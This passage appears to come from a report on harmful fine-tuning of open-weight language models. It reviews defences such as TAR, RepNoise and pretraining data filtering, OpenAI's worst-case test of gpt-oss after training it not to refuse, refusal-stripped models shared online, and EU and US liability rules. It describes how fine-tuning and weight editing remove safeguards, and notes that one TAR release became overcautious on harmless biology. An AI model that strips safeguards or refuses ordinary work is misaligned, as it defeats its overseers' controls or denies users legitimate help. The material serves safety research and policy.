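Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. With only two tokens, an even split gives an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 0.06. A model with high entropy on harmful text is close to guessing each word. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step.

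They applied TAR to Llama 3 8B and tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on specialist topics used as a stand-in for knowledge of weapons. They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 25. The last column covers general-knowledge questions outside the restricted subject.

| Restricted subject | No defence | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, without → with TAR |
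|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

These were impressive results at the time. With the best of the other defences tested, biosecurity accuracy climbed back to 61.3% after the attacks. But TAR also removed a good deal of the model's general knowledge. The biosecurity version lost about 30% of its margin over chance on subjects that the defence was not meant to affect.

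TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test prompts, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the released biosecurity model, using the original code and running each attack five times with only the random seed changed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, reaching about 45% accuracy. In the reruns, the best result for each attack was above 60%, not far below the undefended Llama's accuracy.

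The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the first tests weren't wrong, but they measured too few runs. If a defence holds in 80% of runs, an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.8^5$). An average over 26 attacks is a weak measure of security for a similar reason, since an attacker will keep only the model from the most successful run.

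Biosecurity accuracy also largely returned after training on text unrelated to the restricted knowledge. That text couldn't have taught the model the answers, so TAR must have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Qi, Wei and colleagues found the same problem in RepNoise, another group's defence, which pushes the model's internal states on harmful text towards random noise. In some repeat runs, the RepNoise model became about as harmful as a Llama 2 model without the defence.

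Measurements taken before any attack could also be misleading. An early release of the TAR model scored near chance on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but above 45% when the researchers changed how they presented the questions and read the answers. A later release fixed this but became overcautious about harmless biology questions.

Tamirisa and colleagues earlier claimed that TAR resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, as quoted by Qi, Wei and colleagues. The current version of the TAR paper cites the re-evaluation by Qi, Wei and colleagues and claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence covers, and compare this with the rating of safes. One rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similarly limited rating would suit TAR, which still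 made some attacks less reliable.

In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that none of the defences they tested, including TAR, fully protected a model from misuse. Even before any attack, the Llama 3.1 8B model they trained with TAR scored 47.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 68.0% without TAR, losing nearly half of its margin over chance. TAR's developers might have found settings that did less damage. Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection will have to eliminate harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

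### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to make an open-weight model withstand harmful fine-tuning by never teaching it the harmful knowledge. An attacker would then have to teach the model that knowledge from scratch, which takes more data and training than bringing back something it already knows.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested the idea by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

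Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches every document for a list of specialist terms and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them. This clears more than 90% of documents with very little computation. A small language model, trained on documents labelled by experts, then filters the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the main model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list had caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

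They then fine-tuned the finished models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of the best defences that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't raise their biothreat scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal states when it processes harmful material. So filtering also protects against accidental damage by honest users, at least for this kind of knowledge.

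O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and non-biology subjects. Developers would accept this much more readily than TAR's drawbacks, although the tests may have missed some effects of removing so much text. The models were also weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions, and they didn't train any of the models to hold a conversation.

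They took more care than most with the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can do fairly well without any knowledge of biology. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Some of the accuracy recovered in the TAR results may also have come from better guessing, but always choosing the longest answer can't by itself explain scores above 60%.

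O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't a large amount in absolute terms. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and someone who can run a few hundred steps can usually run thousands. They think good training data will be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and those are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. The dangerous material itself should be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

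Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could still use information that had been filtered out of their training data. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. A model adds little by repeating a document that a person already has and could read, but it would add more if it could search through hundreds of papers and connect them.

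Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Other groups filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise scientific facts because they appear in few documents, so a developer can remove most of them. Rudeness and compliance with harmful requests don't depend on rare facts, and a model can learn them from almost anywhere in the data. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from learning virology, but it wouldn't stop a user from tuning the model to write scams.

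They also tried teaching a model false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the biothreat papers with errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone. Fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores, perhaps because the models still learned enough vocabulary from the papers to guess well.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with a much larger model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the model's pretraining data and used about half as much text from several biology datasets. The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and did the same to o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two then did about equally well on biology.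 Halving the amount of biology text is a much weaker measure than removing nearly every relevant document, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. The result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it shows that a light version of the approach may achieve very little.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI also asked what would happen if the safeguards failed. Developers usually test the model as released and count a refusal as a good result, even though a user can train the model not to refuse. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields and measured how capable it became. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from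 scratch.

They used reinforcement learning throughout. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with no loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it to answer specialist questions and find errors in laboratory procedures while using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. They didn't release the tuned models.

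In biology, the tuned model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. OpenAI compared it with a version of o3, a closed model released in April 2025, that also did not refuse. On OpenAI's four internal tests, the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was generally the strongest of the open models, ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but some of its leads were within the margin of error. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

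The cybersecurity training had almost no effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In larger simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from managing time poorly and using tools clumsily.

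Under its internal framework, OpenAI classifies a model's capability as High if it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, and the tuned gpt-oss did no better overall. Wallace and colleagues write that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They describe the added biological risk as small but not zero.

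The test was a clear improvement on counting refusals, but it shows only what one team achieved with the methods it had at the time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so another team might get better results from the model. The weights will also remain available as training methods improve. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack, and they can't show whether someone would succeed in a laboratory.

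OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The true lead of gpt-oss over those models may therefore be smaller than the measured one, which would strengthen the conclusion drawn from the comparison.

A more serious problem is that comparing each new model with existing ones can justify a long series of small steps. If each of ten releases scored three points above the best open model before it, the tenth would score 30 points above the starting level, though no single release would look like a big change. Wallace and colleagues raise this danger themselves and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

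Results for gpt-oss can't substitute for testing a newer model, so each developer would have to repeat the test. Shortly before gpt-oss came out, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models were comprehensively testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. That finding predates 2026's models, so it doesn't show whether their developers have run such tests. Someone assessing one of those models can check whether its release documents report dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning, or only how often the released version refuses harmful requests.

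### Altered models already in circulation

Many people who want a model without refusals don't need to fine-tune one, because others have already published thousands. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 31 May 2026, counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals had been removed by editing the weights directly, up from about 600 in 2024. According to a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, these outnumber the models on the site whose safeguards were removed in other ways, including fine-tuning.

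The count measures how many models are available, not how many people use them or for what. It may include many versions of the same few originals, and it leaves out models shared elsewhere. Evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal because the models run on people's own computers. Some uses are legitimate, such as cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of possible terrorist attacks.

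Tamirisa and colleagues designed and tested TAR against fine-tuning, so its results don't show that refusals would survive other changes to the weights, such as direct editing. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2024 that refusals in Llama 2 Chat depended on a small share of the weights. Filtering pretraining data should hold up better against direct editing, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had.

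Honest users may also download an altered model by mistake, or choose one because they are tired of needless refusals. If they then fine-tune it for a product, methods for preserving refusals during training won't help, because the model has none left. The simplest precaution is to download the starting model from the developer's own page.

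## Who answers for a fine-tuned model?

Most people who fine-tune a model have no special legal duty to check that it is still safe. The EU has the most detailed rules, but they exclude nearly all fine-tuning because it uses so little computing power. California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models, not the people who later alter them. Someone harmed by a fine-tuned model may still be able to sue under ordinary liability law, and vendors can enforce their own terms.

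### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The provider is normally the developer that first offers the model in the EU under its own name, even for free. It must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also test for and reduce serious dangers, report incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

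The Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

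A modifier who crosses the threshold must document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model carries systemic risk, though, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now. Its *General FAQ* goes further, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Because the threshold is only an indicator, a small training run that greatly increased a model's systemic risk might still make the modifier a provider. But the FAQ treats the one-third figure as the actual condition, so the Commission seems unlikely to pursue such a case soon.

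### The sum for an 8-billion-parameter model

For many language models, the Commission suggests estimating computing power as

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about $6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$.

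A company that updates all the weights on 10 million tokens of its own data uses $6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^7 = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The threshold is 500,000 times higher. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the company would need a third as many tokens as the original developer used, or 5 trillion, to reach the threshold. Tinker charged $0.40 per million tokens for a model of this size in January 2026, so 10 million tokens would cost $4 and 5 trillion would cost $2 million.

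The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much safety training is lost. Guo and colleagues undid most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals with only 100 ordinary examples. If those examples averaged 100 tokens each, one pass through them took about $4.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or 500 million times less than the threshold. Someone who removed the refusals this way, for a few cents, would not become a provider. A company that trained the same model on 6 trillion tokens of medical text would become one, even if it included plenty of safety examples and the model ended up refusing more reliably than the original.

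The threshold makes more sense for the Act's other aims. A company can calculate before training whether it will cross the threshold, and a modification large enough to do so will usually involve a lot of new data, which the documentation and copyright duties address. Those duties wouldn't restore a model's refusals. Only the systemic-risk rules require a provider to reduce dangers, and they will apply to few people who fine-tune.

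### The developer, the tuner and the host

On a closed-weight service, the vendor may remain responsible for tuned versions. The Commission decides case by case whether the original provider or the customer has modified a model, and it says control over the weights may be an important factor when customers fine-tune through a vendor's service. Under its guidelines, further development by the provider is part of the same model's life cycle. If the vendor counts as the modifier, its duty to keep assessing systemic risk should therefore extend to tuned versions. This inference combines two separate passages of the guidelines, and no court has tested it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that newer guidance also ties responsibility partly to operational control.

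With an open-weight model, the developer usually doesn't know who has tuned it. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act doesn't require modifiers to inform the original provider. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. A vendor can do that with its customers, but a developer that releases weights under Apache 2.0 has no such contract with the people who download them.

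Hosts have few duties under these rules. When a developer uploads a model to an online repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that people have altered to remove their refusals. The site isn't the provider of these models, and the people who altered them used far too little computing power to become providers, so neither has a provider's duties. Services such as Tinker, which run the training but let the customer download the weights, are harder to classify, and the guidelines give no example of one.

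A company can take on heavier duties because of how it uses a tuned model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, published online in December 2025, describe six ways to become a provider under the Act. One is to use an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose. They write that if a personnel department uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even without fine-tuning. They also think, by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems, that a company should become a provider when it puts its name on someone else's general-purpose model. On that reading, calling the model "PromptCompany-GPT" would create duties that calling it "UnicornGPT" would avoid.

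### What the Commission can now enforce

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). The office can demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build on someone else's model can report suspected breaches by its provider through a dedicated channel.

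The European Commission will probably try technical discussions with a provider before imposing fines. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these discussions as the preferred tool, with formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. Staffing may also limit enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare also notes that the EU's delay to its rules for high-risk systems doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

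Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The later deadline applies to Llama 3.1 and many other models that people still tune. A recall would have much less effect on an open-weight model than on a closed one, because it wouldn't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

### Who pays if a tuned model causes harm?

The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability, so a company far below the one-third threshold can still have to pay compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the directive and may be liable for defects. They would like "substantial" to mean the same thing in the directive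 and the AI Act, so that every company that becomes a provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive, and vice versa.

A claimant or a court then has to work out whose training caused the fault. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the base model and running the same tests on both versions. If the original refuses a dangerous request and the tuned version complies, the fault probably came from the tuning or the customer's product setup. They think the original developer should generally not answer for such faults, unless, for example, it failed to warn customers of a known weakness. Developers have known since 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a vendor that sells fine-tuning without mentioning this could find it harder to argue that it isn't responsible.

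Anyone who still has an open-weight model's original files can easily run this comparison, but no one can run it on a closed model once the vendor retires the starting model. Customers of OpenAI or Google who save the starting model's answers to a fixed set of test prompts before then will still have some evidence.

### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Some of the main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

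Customers who tune a frontier model don't normally become frontier developers, because under the law that status depends on how much computing power a developer has itself used or plans to use. A company would have to repeat the 10-million-token run about 200 million times to reach the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The 8-billion-parameter starting model isn't a frontier model either, since its training used about 1/140 of that amount. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model, which is the closest the law comes to requiring disclosure after fine-tuning.

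New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning either.

In mid-2026, the debate in Washington was mostly about where models come from. In July, officials were reportedly considering whether to stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The Next Web reported that the White House had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Neither a ban nor sanctions would set duties for people who alter a model, but a ban could affect US companies that tune Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi.

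### Does fine-tuning make closed models as risky as open ones?

A 2024 policy brief from Stanford University argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. One reason to keep a model's weights private is to keep its safeguards in place, but customers who can change the weights through a service can damage a closed model's refusals too. In early experiments, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples did more damage to the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo than to the open-weight Llama 2, so a law that covered only downloadable models would not have applied to the more damaged model.

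But refusals are only one of a closed model's safeguards. The vendor can still filter the tuned model's inputs and outputs, keep logs, suspend the customer and delete the model. It can also stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing, though it hasn't said why. A vendor can't do any of this with a model that someone runs at home.

How much of the gap these protections preserve depends on how well they work, and vendors publish little about that. If a tuned model has lost its refusals and the vendor's filters miss a request for help with a scam, the answer may be much like an open model's. The vendor could still find the request in its logs and close the account, provided it keeps logs for that customer and someone reviews them.

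The brief seems right about refusals but too pessimistic if read as a claim about the whole service. Capability also matters, since a closed model without refusals could do more damage than a weaker open one. That is a good reason to be cautious about offering fine-tuning for the most capable models.

Closing a service also has a drawback, because some honest customers will move to open-weight models, where no vendor checks their data or tests the result.

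### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 signatories at first, and the number passed 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and that Anthropic had not signed.

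Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first argues that open weights let companies build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. The signatories accept that developers lose control of a model after release and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They argue against a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and because many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

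Anthropic replied on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes that the company has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks open models may carry more risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he argues that banning US businesses from using them wouldn't help, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate ones. He proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

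Both sides oppose a ban, but they disagree mainly about whether openness helps safety. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

The research on fine-tuning gives each side some support. Most of the detailed evidence on why refusals fail comes from open-weight models, because outsiders could inspect and retrain them. But the same research has not yet produced a safeguard that reliably survives harmful fine-tuning.

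Both sides also have money at stake. The signatories include Together AI, Fireworks, Databricks and Nebius, which sell services for open models. Anthropic sells closed models, and The Next Web points out that the alleged distillation of Fable gives Anthropic a direct commercial grievance. Neither text proposes a rule for who should be responsible when a customer's fine-tuning weakens a model.

### Which rules would reach a tuned model?

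A rule could apply at four points.

| Rule | Who it could reach | Who it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The tuner must assess or test the tuned model | Companies that offer tuned models to others | Anonymous users, and people who tune for private use |
| The host must check training jobs or uploaded models | Customers of hosted services, and people who share altered models publicly | Anyone who trains and runs a model on their own machines |
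| The tuner must publish safety results from before and after tuning | Businesses with customers who would read them | Anyone willing to hide or invent results |
| The developer must test a deliberately altered version before release | Every later user, because the test can stop or delay the release | Dangers that appear only with later training methods |

Hacker and Holweg compare three ways of deciding which tuners should have duties. Regulators could treat every fine-tuned model as substantially changed until tests show otherwise, which reflects the evidence on small training runs but could overwhelm a small company. They could rely on computing power alone, as the Commission mostly does. Hacker and Holweg prefer the third option, which is to keep the one-third threshold and add a short, structured review of what might go wrong, so that a modification with major new risks creates duties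 however little computing power it used.

Their review would improve on the Commission's rule, but it could still miss accidental damage. They expect training on hate speech to fail the review and training on well-curated industrial data generally to pass. But ordinary data can weaken refusals too, and a reviewer who looks only at the data can't detect this. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning would be a better trigger. The test needs a few hundred prompts and an automatic judge, which even a small company can usually afford.

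Published test results would help customers compare products only if companies used demanding tests. The maths-tuned Llama 2 looked almost harmless on one set of requests but not on another, and a company choosing its own test has a reason to pick the easier one. A disclosure rule would therefore need to specify the test prompts and the judge, and require new prompts from time to time so that companies don't train on them. Hacker and Holweg also propose a public database of models and their modifications, which could hold the results.

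Duties on hosts are easier to enforce than duties on tuners, because there are far fewer hosts. A law could require repositories to label models whose refusals have been removed, so that honest users don't download one by mistake. But strict rules might push some users to other sites or their own machines, and many altered models have legitimate uses in research.

Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing falls under the last row of the table, but testing only the released version would reveal little about how the model behaves after fine-tuning. The tester would have to fine-tune the model first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and assess it without its refusals. For an open-weight model, this has to happen before release, because no later rule can recall the weights. A closed-weight vendor can repeat the test whenever training methods improve and stop offering fine-tuning for a model that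 fails.
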